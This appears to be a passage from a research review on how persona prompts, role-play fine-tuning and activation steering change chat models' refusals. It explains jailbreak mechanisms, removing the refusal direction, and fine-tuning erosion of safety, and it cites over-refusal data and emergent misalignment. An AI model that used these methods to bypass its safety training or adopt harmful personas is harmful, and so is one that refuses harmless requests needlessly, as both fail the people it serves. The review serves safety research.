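# How persona prompting and role-play fine-tuning affect safety behaviour in chat models

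## Personas, refusals and how both are measured

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained to hold a conversation. By default it answers as a polite, helpful assistant, but a developer or user can have it answer as a pirate, a tax lawyer or a figure from a novel. Researchers call such a character a persona. People usually assign a persona to change how the model sounds, but it can also change how often the model refuses harmful requests, whether it states falsehoods and how it portrays groups of people. Researchers disagree about why.

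Companies sell chatbots whose main appeal is a character, and businesses routinely assign a role to the assistants they deploy. A safety test of the default assistant may not show how either kind of product behaves.

### From predicting text to playing an assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large collection of documents. Developers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. This training does not tie the model to one speaker. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a model at this stage as able to play different characters by predicting what each might say.

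Post-training then teaches the model to play one character, the Assistant, which is meant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers fine-tune the model (train it further) on curated conversations. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well on a scoring model built from human ratings, and some developers train the chat model to follow a written list of principles. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant character.

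A chat model's input normally begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions from whoever deploys the model. The user often doesn't see it. A system prompt can set the topic, tone, rules and character without changing the model's weights.

### Four ways to give a model a character

The simplest way to give a chat model a persona is with a persona prompt, an instruction to answer as a given character, profession or type of person. The instruction usually goes in the system prompt, and the persona lasts only as long as the prompt is in place. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions of about 50 words that set personality traits, such as high or low agreeableness. Lu and colleagues use prompts for 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive.

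Role-play fine-tuning changes a chat model's weights by training it further on dialogue written in the voice of a character. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues did this for 95 characters, with a separate model for each. Models can write the dialogue. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a library of 12 characters from a novel and 13 invented for the same world. Each has one version for male users and one for female users, for a total of 50 character prompts. A commercial model plays the characters, a second model plays the people talking to them, and the transcripts become training data. They presumably pass on some of the commercial model's habits, including how cautious it is.

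Character training also changes the weights, but it aims to change the assistant's default personality, which appears without a persona prompt. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this technique, which large AI companies already used, in *Open Character Training*. They begin with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as one about finding tactful ways to bring humour into serious topics. A teacher model answers questions while acting out the constitution, and training pushes the student model toward the teacher's answers and away from its own. The student then writes reflections on its new character and holds conversations with itself, and is trained on those texts too. The researchers made eleven characters this way, ranging from humorous and loving to deliberately malicious. Character training differs from role-play fine-tuning more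 in purpose than in method, and a malicious "default personality" is hard to place in either category.

Many fine-tuning experiments, including those of Maiya and colleagues, use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights, trains a pair of much smaller matrices beside them and adds the product of the pair to the original weights. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

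Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes as it runs, without needing a prompt or training. It requires access to those numbers, so this research relies on models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

### Directions, steering and projection

Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activation, and passes it to the next layer. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the mean activation on one set of prompts from the mean on a contrasting set gives a direction in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted the mean over 128 harmless instructions from the mean over 128 harmful ones at many layers and token positions. They kept the difference that worked best in validation tests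 as the "refusal direction".

The same subtraction works for personality. Li and colleagues use 200 pairs of texts, with one text in each pair high in a trait and the other low. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) takes its means over two sets of replies to the same prompts, one consistent with an unsafe persona and one not. The experimenters take the direction from a model already fine-tuned on that persona and add it to a different model.

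In a two-dimensional example, the mean activation is (6,2) on harmful prompts and (4,2) on harmless ones. The difference is (2,0), and dividing it by its length gives the unit direction (1,0). A single activation in the same example is (3,4).

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction. Adding it twice gives (3,4) + 2 × (1,0) = (5,4).
- Projecting out removes whatever the activation already has along the direction. That amount is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so the result is (3,4) − 3 × (1,0) = (0,4).

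*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the two operations on an activation x, with r a unit direction, as x′ = x + αr (addition) and x′ = x − (x·r)r (projection). The experimenter chooses the strength α of the addition, but projection has no adjustable strength because it always sets the component along r to zero.

Across 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues found that projecting out the refusal direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal* disputes that a single direction fully accounts for refusal. How role-play affects the refusal direction is a separate question.

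In real models, the directions for different properties can overlap, so steering along one can change another. The toy example leaves this out. Suppose that (1,0) represents a personality trait and refusal lies along (0.6,0.8). The activation (3,4) then has a refusal component of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Steering two units away from the trait changes the activation to (1,4) and lowers the refusal component to 3.8, even though the experimenter only meant to change the personality. Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of overlap partly explains their steering results on one Llama model. A drop in refusals during a steering experiment may therefore be only weak evidence about the effect of the character itself.

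### Checking that the persona took hold

If a persona leaves refusals unchanged, it may be harmless, or the model may never have adopted it. Experiments therefore need to measure whether the model adopted the persona. Lu and colleagues use a second language model to sort answers into three groups: fully in the role, partly in the role while still identifying as an AI, and not in the role at all. The middle group matters because models told to be a lawyer typically offered legal help but still described themselves as language models.

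Zhao and colleagues measure how closely the wording of an answer overlaps with reference answers written in character. Catchphrases and knowledge of the story raise this score, so it is a fairly weak test of personality. Maiya and colleagues instead tell the model to pick one of two traits and act on it without naming it, and another model guesses the choice from the answer. From 25,000 such trials they compute chess-style ratings for the traits, which show which ones training has made the model more or less likely to express.

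### Three kinds of harm

The most studied harm is weakened refusal, where the model helps with a harmful request that it would otherwise have declined. Misconceptions and unfair representations of people are harms in the content of an answer, and they can appear even when the question is innocent. A persona might worsen one of these three harms without affecting the others.

*SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provides convenient terms for discussing misconceptions and unfair representations. It is a safety test of about 21,000 questions in six domains, which are divided into 16 tasks and 66 finer categories. The task "Propagating false beliefs", in the domain "Misinformation Harms", covers topics such as science denialism and historical revisionism, and its definition includes the phrase "false beliefs and misconceptions". The task "Unfair representation", in the domain "Representation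 & Toxicity Harms", covers the misrepresentation, under-representation or over-representation of identities, groups or perspectives. Its categories are stereotyping by race and ethnicity, age, gender, disability, religion and location.

SALAD-Bench's category names are more useful here than its scores. Its questions invite stereotypes or falsehoods, and a model that declines to answer counts as safe. A model can therefore score well on "Unfair representation" by refusing readily, so a good score does not establish that it portrays people fairly when it does answer.

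### Counting refusals and harmful answers

The refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged unsafe. The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass safety training, but researchers also use the measure for ordinary persona prompts.

It is tempting to treat one rate as the mirror image of the other. An invented example shows the trouble. Put the same 100 harmful requests to a model twice, without a persona and then with one, and sort the answers:

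| | Refused | Harmful | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| With persona | 70 | 12 | 18 |

The refusal rate falls by 25 points, but the attack success rate rises by only 9. The other 16 answers in every 100 are incoherent, or perhaps off topic, such as a pirate song that never addresses the question. Reporting only refusals would therefore make this persona look almost three times as damaging as it is. A crude refusal count can also understate harm, because an answer that opens with an apology is counted as a refusal even if it then supplies the instructions.

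A model can have a low measured refusal rate without complying with unsafe requests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models on 100 unsafe prompts and found low refusal rates for Anthropic's models. Their answers had directed users to support services without an outright refusal, and the automatic classifier labelled this as engagement, even though the content did not comply with the requests. Arditi and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each answer separately for refusal and harmfulness.

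A fall in refusals can be an improvement if the refusals were needless. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal and unsafe answers to toxic prompts in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.03). Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and answered 0.3% of toxic ones unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3% and answered 29.7% unsafely. Airavata, a model developed for India, did badly on both measures, with 40.7% and 11.7%. A persona study that includes no harmless requests cannot show whether a model that refuses less has become less safe or is only refusing fewer harmless requests.

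Attack success also depends on how a model is given its persona. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li and colleagues gave models the same personas by prompting and by steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean attack success rate was 17.3% with prompting and 61.8% with steering, while on Gemma-3-27B it was 31.6% with prompting and 10.8% with steering. Because the more effective method differed between the two models, a result from one method is weak evidence about the other.

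### Who decides what counts as a refusal

Test sets run to thousands of answers, too many for people to read. Early studies searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", which is fast but often wrong. Another method uses a judge model, a language model that labels another model's answers as refusals, harmful answers or something else. In the SALAD-Bench tests, Li and colleagues scored phrase searching at 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their own judge model at 0.82. Zhao and colleagues use GPT-4o to count refusals, and *Persona Non Grata* uses Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content.

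Phrase matching is especially bad at detecting refusals from personas. When Maiya and colleagues asked their character-trained models where to buy steroids, the poetic one replied with a meditation on how rivers carve stone. They reasonably count this as a refusal, but the lines they quote contain no phrase that a keyword list would catch.

Judge models do better, though how much depends on what they are judging. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. (The paper swaps its two percentages, but 22% fits its counts and its remark that there are fewer ratings toward the harmful end of the scale.) Four widely used judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance on average.

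That alarming result comes from hard cases. One judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful, and some answers came from attacks that try a request up to 10,000 times and so accumulate answers that the judge wrongly flags. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) drew 300 answers without that filter and had two people label each for harmful help, refusal and coherence. They disagreed on 34. Among the rest, the study's judge labelled five answers harmful that both people considered safe, and it never labelled an answer safe that both considered harmful. Both studies suggest that judges overstate harm more than they miss it, although *A Coin Flip for Safety* could hardly have found missed harm, since its raters never saw the answers that the first judge had passed as safe.

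Comparisons can also be misleading when the same judge scores every answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a set of fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku appeared more vulnerable instead. Persona experiments can have the same problem because personas change the style of the answers, and a judge may misread a villain's monologue more often than the Assistant character's plain prose. The judge alone could produce a difference of a few percentage points between two personas, but probably not a difference of forty, particularly if people have checked a sample of the answers.

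## Three explanations of why a persona changes safety behaviour

A prompt to talk like a pirate asks for nothing harmful, so it is not obvious why it should affect what a model refuses. Researchers have three main explanations. The competing objectives account is that a role adds demands that outweigh the demand to refuse. The character account is that refusing is a trait of the Assistant character, and that this trait weakens when the model plays someone else. The erosion account is that almost any further training weakens the effects of safety training, and the character in the data matters little. Researchers developed these ideas mostly to explain other things, such as jailbreaks or the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, so applying them to personas takes some inference.

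### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) examines why jailbreaks still worked on models trained extensively to refuse. Developers train a chat model to continue text as its pretraining data would, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. These aims agree on most requests. In the paper's account, a jailbreak makes them conflict, so that a refusal that avoids harm would serve the other two aims poorly.

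In one simple attack, the user tells the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The model complies because the instruction is harmless and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. It then goes on to answer the request, because text in the pretraining data rarely turns from eager agreement to refusal. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the attack largely stopped working, so the content of the opening matters, not just the presence of an extra instruction.

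Role-play adds many more instructions. Wei and colleagues attribute the success of one widely shared role-play jailbreak to its dense instructions for playing the character and its demand that answers begin with the character's name. They also describe attacks that use style, such as banning long words, which makes the model's usual formal refusals unlikely. A pirate's voice could presumably have the same effect, even if the pirate isn't a villain. The explanation also applies to prompts without a character. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, a 2026 paper that restates it, gives the example of a harmful request framed as research or education, which the paper treats as pressure on the aim of being helpful.

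Two results in *Jailbroken* fit this explanation. One villainous character never worked on GPT-4 when it came in a user's message, but often did when the same text was the system prompt. Only the standing of the instruction had changed, although the character account could also explain this result, since a system prompt is better evidence of who is speaking. The role-play jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4 failed almost completely on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, as one would expect if training had simply put more weight on refusing.

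Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem. The training objective behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, rewards good answers but also penalises the model for drifting far from its pretrained state. Safety training of this kind has to trade off these two goals whatever the size of the model.

The same paper offers another explanation of jailbreaks, mismatched generalisation, which is easy to confuse with competing objectives. Pretraining covers far more ground than safety training, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form, such as encoded text, without having learned to refuse it in that form. A sufficiently strange role might have the same effect. The two explanations differ in what happens inside the model. If objectives compete, the model presumably recognises the harm but follows other demands, whereas under mismatched generalisation nothing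 prompts a refusal. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of the commercial models they tested, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) examines this difference in role-play by analysing harm recognition and refusal separately.

### The Assistant as one character among many

The character account begins with the base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained. If the model is given the opening of a script that introduces a helpful assistant, it continues with the sort of thing such an assistant would say. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) conclude that the plain assistant is also a role, so role-play is not a special mode that a chatbot enters.

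"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser who has not settled on a part. At any point many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has not picked one. If the player asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. Its character is similarly unsettled. A jailbroken chatbot that issues threats therefore shows that the model can play unpleasant characters, not that one was hiding behind the polite character.

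Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they called it unclear how far the idea survives reinforcement learning. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) restates it with a helpful assistant as the default character and a vast range of others that a user can prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, make the fullest case that it does survive. Their persona selection model has four parts:

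- Pretraining gives a model a distribution over characters, which includes rival hypotheses about what the Assistant is like.
- Each post-training example, an input x with a desired output y, acts as evidence. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and the others lose it.
- The result is still a distribution, so chance and the content of the conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears.
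- The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the finished product behaves.

The second part resembles Bayes' rule, P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character). A character's weight after an example is proportional to its earlier weight times the probability that the character would have given that answer.

Marks and colleagues draw much of their evidence from surprising effects of training. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, behaves harmfully on unrelated prompts. Their explanation is that someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is more likely to be malicious in general. Training on the same code doesn't have this broad effect if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising one for playing a bully in a school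 play. In another case, a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

They also point to behaviour that nobody seems to have trained for, such as a Claude model telling a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. They cite interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, as evidence that models represent the Assistant with many of the same features they use for characters in pretraining text.

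A commenter on the persona selection model objected that this reasoning could also have explained the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so if training on it had left models benign, that would have seemed to confirm the reasoning too. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training data look egregious, not accidental. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives nine times as much weight to a careless Assistant as to a malicious one. If both would write the code in the training data equally often, training on it doesn't change the ratio, however many examples there are. If the malicious one is five times as likely to write it, two examples change the ratio of careless to malicious from 9:1 to 9:25. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, so the commenter's request for surprising predictions made in advance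 seems fair.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The experimenters fine-tuned chat models on short stories about people. In one set, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. In ordinary conversations afterwards, the Assistant adopted the bee habit more often than the crow habit. A system prompt that made it dismissive reversed this preference. The models had apparently learned to associate habits with types of character, and a persona prompt brought out the habits of its type. Talking about bees is not a safety behaviour, but the Assistant also learned to respond to insults with subtly harmful advice after training on stories in which helpful people did so.

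According to the paper, the results may conflict with the persona selection model because the stories contain no AI characters. In training, the Assistant only wrote stories on request, which is weak evidence about its own habits. The results support the broader character account better than they support the specific claim that each training example is evidence about whoever produced it.

How a persona prompt should affect refusals depends on whether a villain persona replaces the Assistant or the Assistant is only acting, in which case it may keep its own standards, as a decent actor playing Iago does. Marks and colleagues discuss "actor" characters of this kind, but we can't tell from their account alone which case a prompt produces. The answers that Lu and colleagues classed as partly in role, in which a model playing a lawyer still identified itself as a language model, look more like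 acting.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. One extreme possibility is that the underlying model has alien goals and only plays the Assistant. The other is that it resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. They also allow for a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Two of their observations fit poorly with the idea that refusal belongs only to the Assistant. First, post-training adds a few internal features that the base model lacks, and these often relate to refusal. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes the subject instead of continuing instructions for making a biological weapon, even when the text is not a dialogue and no Assistant is speaking. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. Some refusal might equally work like a content filter that applies to every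 character.

Interpretability tools may find features inherited from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for Marks and colleagues' account look stronger than it is. Heavier reinforcement learning could also produce goals that belong to no character, although Marks and colleagues had not found their account less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

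### Erosion of shallow safety training

The erosion account starts from how little safety training seems to change. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call safety training shallow when it mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer. When they compared chat models with their base models on a set of harmful answers, the token probabilities differed sharply at the start and much less later. They also gave base models, which had no safety training, the opening words of a refusal. The models usually completed the answer safely, because pretraining had already taught them how refusals continue.

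The probability π of a harmful answer h to a request x is the product of two factors, one for its first token and one for the rest:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₍>₁₎ | x, h₁)

In the extreme case, training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model looks perfectly safe, but it would finish the harmful answer if anything supplied the first token.

Ordinary training rarely teaches a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training almost never corrects what would come next.

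Shallow safety training is also easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on harmful examples, the training signal was strongest on the first few tokens, and a few updates removed most refusals. Qi and a different group of co-authors had found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken refusals, and the later team suspects that something similar happens there. To check this, they trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. It lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data, though harmful data could still make it unsafe.

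Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that the weakness is in the model's last layers. They think pretraining gives a model representations of harmful content, and safety training builds a route from those representations to refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data makes the last layers unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights, so the route fails even though the representations survive. In a fine-tuned model, the internal signal for refusing still rose from layer to layer, but the signal for complying rose higher. A few safety examples restored refusals, which would be surprising if the model had lost its representations of harmful content.

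Guo and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from a few unusual examples that conflicted with safety training. They fine-tuned on the examples that conflicted with it most, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. All three sets did comparable damage. This is probably the best evidence that the content of the data matters little, at least among harmless examples.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why fine-tuning on even an unrelated task could harm safety. The first updates may leave the safety-related directions in the weights alone, but the curvature of the training objective bends later updates into them. Other researchers describe a pull back toward pretraining, which *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises as an elastic return. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), narrower training data strengthen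 this kind of rebound. Dialogue in a single character's voice is narrow data, so role-play fine-tuning might harm safety more than fine-tuning on varied data, even if the character's personality plays no part.

This evidence comes from particular models and settings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding a localised component for some refusals does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. Erosion in the strict sense does not apply to persona prompts, because they leave the weights unchanged. Shallow safety training is still relevant to them because a character's way of speaking may replace the usual opening of a refusal, and the rest of the answer has less protection.

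### What each account predicts

Four questions help distinguish the three explanations. Some of the explanations' predictions follow directly from the arguments, while others depend on which version of an explanation is accepted.

| Question | Competing objectives | Character | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do benign characters also lose safety? | Yes, if the role is demanding | Not much, if the character would refuse as the Assistant does | Yes after fine-tuning, about as much as with similar data that has no character |
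| Is harm still recognised inside the model? | Yes | Probably, but either answer fits | Yes, if only the route to refusal breaks |
| Does the character's morality predict the loss? | Only if it changes what the role demands | Yes | No, if the data are otherwise alike |
| Do unrelated harms appear together? | Only where the role calls for them | Yes, including harm that nobody asked for | Refusals fall on many topics, with no reason for unrequested harm |

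On the competing objectives account, a kindly wizard who must speak in rhyme and never break character could weaken safety behaviour more than a villain described in half a sentence. The character account suggests that the villain would weaken it more. But a character who wishes nobody harm, such as a cheerful pirate, may still have no habit of refusing requests, so a persona's resemblance to the Assistant may matter more than its kindness.

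Testing whether a model still recognises harm in role only partly separates the explanations. An author who writes about a poisoner knows what poison does, so a model could represent the harm accurately while playing someone who ignores it. If recognition disappeared in role, that would favour mismatched generalisation over competing objectives. The result may also depend on where in the text researchers measure recognition. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harm remained deep into an answer, but were far clearer at inserted tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn than in the answer's own text. Shallow safety training would explain why the model does not use this information, and the character account would explain why the information is tied to the Assistant.

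Comparing good and bad characters should be the best test of the character account, but villain prompts also tend to include instructions to ignore rules. If models playing villains comply with harmful requests more often, those instructions could be the cause. A fair comparison of persona prompts needs good and bad characters with equally demanding descriptions. For fine-tuning, the datasets also need to match in size, style and the amount of harmful help they contain.

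The fourth question covers two different outcomes. A model may stop refusing requests about drugs, fraud and weapons all at once, as erosion predicts. Or it may volunteer dangerous advice when someone asks an innocent question. Losing the ability to refuse doesn't explain the second outcome, since there was nothing to refuse, but the character account does. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, loosely defines personas as collections of correlated propensities, so training that brings out one trait should bring out others that usually accompany it. The organisation acknowledges that "persona" may turn out to be an imprecise concept.

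### Where the accounts are compatible

The three explanations conflict only if each is meant to cover every case. Competing objectives could explain most of the effects of persona prompts, and erosion could explain most of the effects of fine-tuning. The character explanation applies to both, but it could be right about why a model produces harmful content nobody requested and wrong about why it simply stops refusing harmful requests.

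The accounts sometimes describe the same event in different terms. When an answer has begun with eager agreement, the model tends to continue with harmful help. Wei and colleagues would say that stopping goes against the pretraining objective. Qi and colleagues would say that the answer has passed the first few tokens, which are the ones safety training controls. Marks and colleagues say that the model infers that the Assistant is complying. These explanations are hard to distinguish from outputs alone, and they may not need to be distinguished, since an inference about the speaker could be how pretraining leads the model to continue.

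Erosion and a change of character may also happen in sequence. Fine-tuning on dull, harmless data could move the model back toward its pretrained state, which has no strong default character. This would weaken the Assistant character without replacing it, and a persona prompt would then change the model's behaviour more easily. Evidence of damage in the last layers would not refute the character account, because a change of character has to happen somewhere in the network. Finding the same damage regardless of which character the data contained would count against that account.

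Role-play fine-tuning is the hardest case to interpret because all three processes can operate at once. The training changes the weights, the data introduce a character, and the fine-tuned model often runs with a persona prompt as well. If the model refuses less than the original, that alone is not evidence for one explanation over the others.

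## Do persona prompts weaken refusals?

Many persona prompts weaken refusals, but the effect ranges from severe to nil, and some personas make a model refuse more. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah and colleagues (2023) used personas to raise GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48%. Later studies cover a wider range of personas, including some not designed as attacks.

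### The same personas on different models

The largest recent drop in refusals comes from *PersonaHate*, in which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models write hate speech as training data for detection software. The researchers collected about 457,000 personas, which are short descriptions of people. More than half were a language model's guesses about who had written hateful posts on the forum 4chan, and the rest came from a general collection. The researchers then chose 2,285 personas and asked the models for each one's views on 34 identity groups, such as Muslims, women and migrant workers.

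For three commercial models, they compared refusals with and without a persona:

| Model | Refused without a persona | Refused with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 87.7% |

Refusals fell by 67 percentage points in one model and by 12 in another. The method was the same for all three models, so much of this difference is presumably due to their safety training.

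The persona probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The persona prompts also presented the request as fiction, and Zhang and colleagues say this framing reduces refusals. The requests may also have differed. In the project's main run, half of the requests were for a persona's favourable views, and the three models answered 70.5%, 20.1% and 12.3% of them. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives exactly the refusal rates in the right-hand column. According to the paper, the table is based on 3,400 prompts per condition, but the match suggests that the right-hand column may come from the main run. If so, easier requests account for part of the drop.

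A model can answer such a request without producing hate speech. Six automated judges labelled the answers from the main run, and an answer counted as hate speech if at least four agreed. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini produced hate speech in 3.6% of its answers, or in response to about 2.5% of all requests. Another analysis of the same model's answers gives much higher rates, 21.3% for the personas from 4chan and 6.8% for the general ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with 3.6%, but in both analyses most answers were not hateful. The rise in harm is therefore much smaller than the fall in refusals. The threefold gap between the two kinds of persona suggests that a character's outlook matters, although a request for a bigot's opinions also calls for more bigoted content than a request for an ordinary person's.

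These models are old. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025. Zhang and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, to classify hate speech, but left them out of their comparison of refusals. The newest models in the experiments below are two fairly small Qwen3.5 models. The leading commercial models of late 2026 may behave differently, in either direction.

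### Personalities with no instruction to misbehave

A persona can weaken refusals even if its description includes nothing about breaking rules. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li and colleagues wrote 25 profiles based on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten profiles set a single trait high or low, ten combine several traits, four represent Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and a mixture of the three, and one is neutral. They put each profile in the system prompt and sent the model about 380 harmful requests on subjects such as fraud, malware and violence.

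The table shows attack success rates for the neutral profile, three of the 24 non-neutral profiles, and the average of all 24. "Kind" means high agreeableness and "careless" means low conscientiousness.

| Model | Neutral | Kind | Careless | Psychopathic | Average of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 2.7% | 41.4% | 27.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 10.2% | 35.2% | 38.3% | 25.2% |
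| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 10.3% | 47.0% | 48.3% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 7.0% | 42.0% | 53.3% | 31.6% |

On average, a personality profile made a harmful answer three to nine times as likely as the neutral profile did, but the effect varied widely between profiles. On Llama, seven of the 24 profiles produced harmful answers less than 6% of the time.

This design comes close to the fair comparison that the character account needs. The descriptions follow one template and are about equally long, and the published examples contain adjectives, not orders to ignore rules. Playing a careless person does not seem much more demanding than playing a kind one, yet Llama gave harmful answers about fifteen times as often in the careless role. A defender of the competing objectives account could reply that carelessness is itself a demand, which a polite, firm refusal would violate. But the account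 would then depend on what the character is like, which brings it close to the character account.

On Llama, the careless persona weakened refusals more than the psychopathic one, so malice doesn't seem to be the decisive trait. A cold and harsh persona reached only 11.3%, and a "competitive achiever", also disagreeable but highly conscientious, reached 4.0%. Perhaps refusing depends on caring about rules and consequences, which an organised but unfriendly person may do more than a sloppy, good-natured one. If so, resembling the conscientious Assistant matters more than being kind. The pattern is weaker on Gemma, where the competitive achiever reached 21.7%.

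The "calm authority" profile is hard to explain in terms of good and bad traits. It is conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable, and each of these traits looks fairly safe on its own. On Gemma, a profile with only the first two traits had an attack success rate of 12.3%, and adding emotional stability raised it to 47.8%. The two Qwen models show a similar jump. Either the traits combine in ways that nobody has explained, or something else in the prompt's wording had an effect.

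Wording matters to some extent. The Machiavellian and narcissistic profiles have identical trait scores and differ mainly in how the prompt frames them. The narcissistic profile did more damage on Llama (35.0% against 23.5%), but the Machiavellian profile did more on Gemma (51.3% against 39.9%). Small differences between two personas on one model are therefore weak evidence about the effects of their personalities.

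The neutral profile is also an imperfect baseline, because its prompt describes a helpful AI assistant while the sample prompts for the other profiles describe a person. Some of the rise in attack success rate could come from telling the model that it is human. This might be happening on the Qwen models, where even the kind persona more than doubled the rate. But on Llama and Gemma, the kind persona had a slightly lower attack success rate than the neutral assistant, so dropping the assistant identity is not harmful in itself.

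The same personas are largely the dangerous ones across models. Li and colleagues ranked the personas on each model and found correlations between the rankings of 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two Qwen models, which are closely related, had the highest correlation. Correlations between models from different families were 0.71 to 0.76, which is still substantial for models from three companies. This suggests that the models have learned similar patterns of how a reckless person would behave, as one would expect if they had learned about character from similar text. The ranking does not hold under activation steering.

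Models that write out their reasoning before answering were also vulnerable. With ten of the profiles in the system prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave harmful answers 21.5% of the time and QwQ-32B 23.3%. DeepSeek's model reasoned at much greater length, with no obvious safety benefit.

All these figures depend on Llama Guard 3, one of the judge models that did little better than chance on the hard cases in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In *Persona Non Grata*, it agreed with the majority of three automated judges, including itself, on 90.5% of 1,500 answers. Three people also labelled 100 answers, but the published score measures how well they agreed with one another, not with Llama Guard. Llama Guard's errors could shift the percentages somewhat but are unlikely to explain a range from 3% to 41% on one model.

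### Why harmless examples lowered the risk

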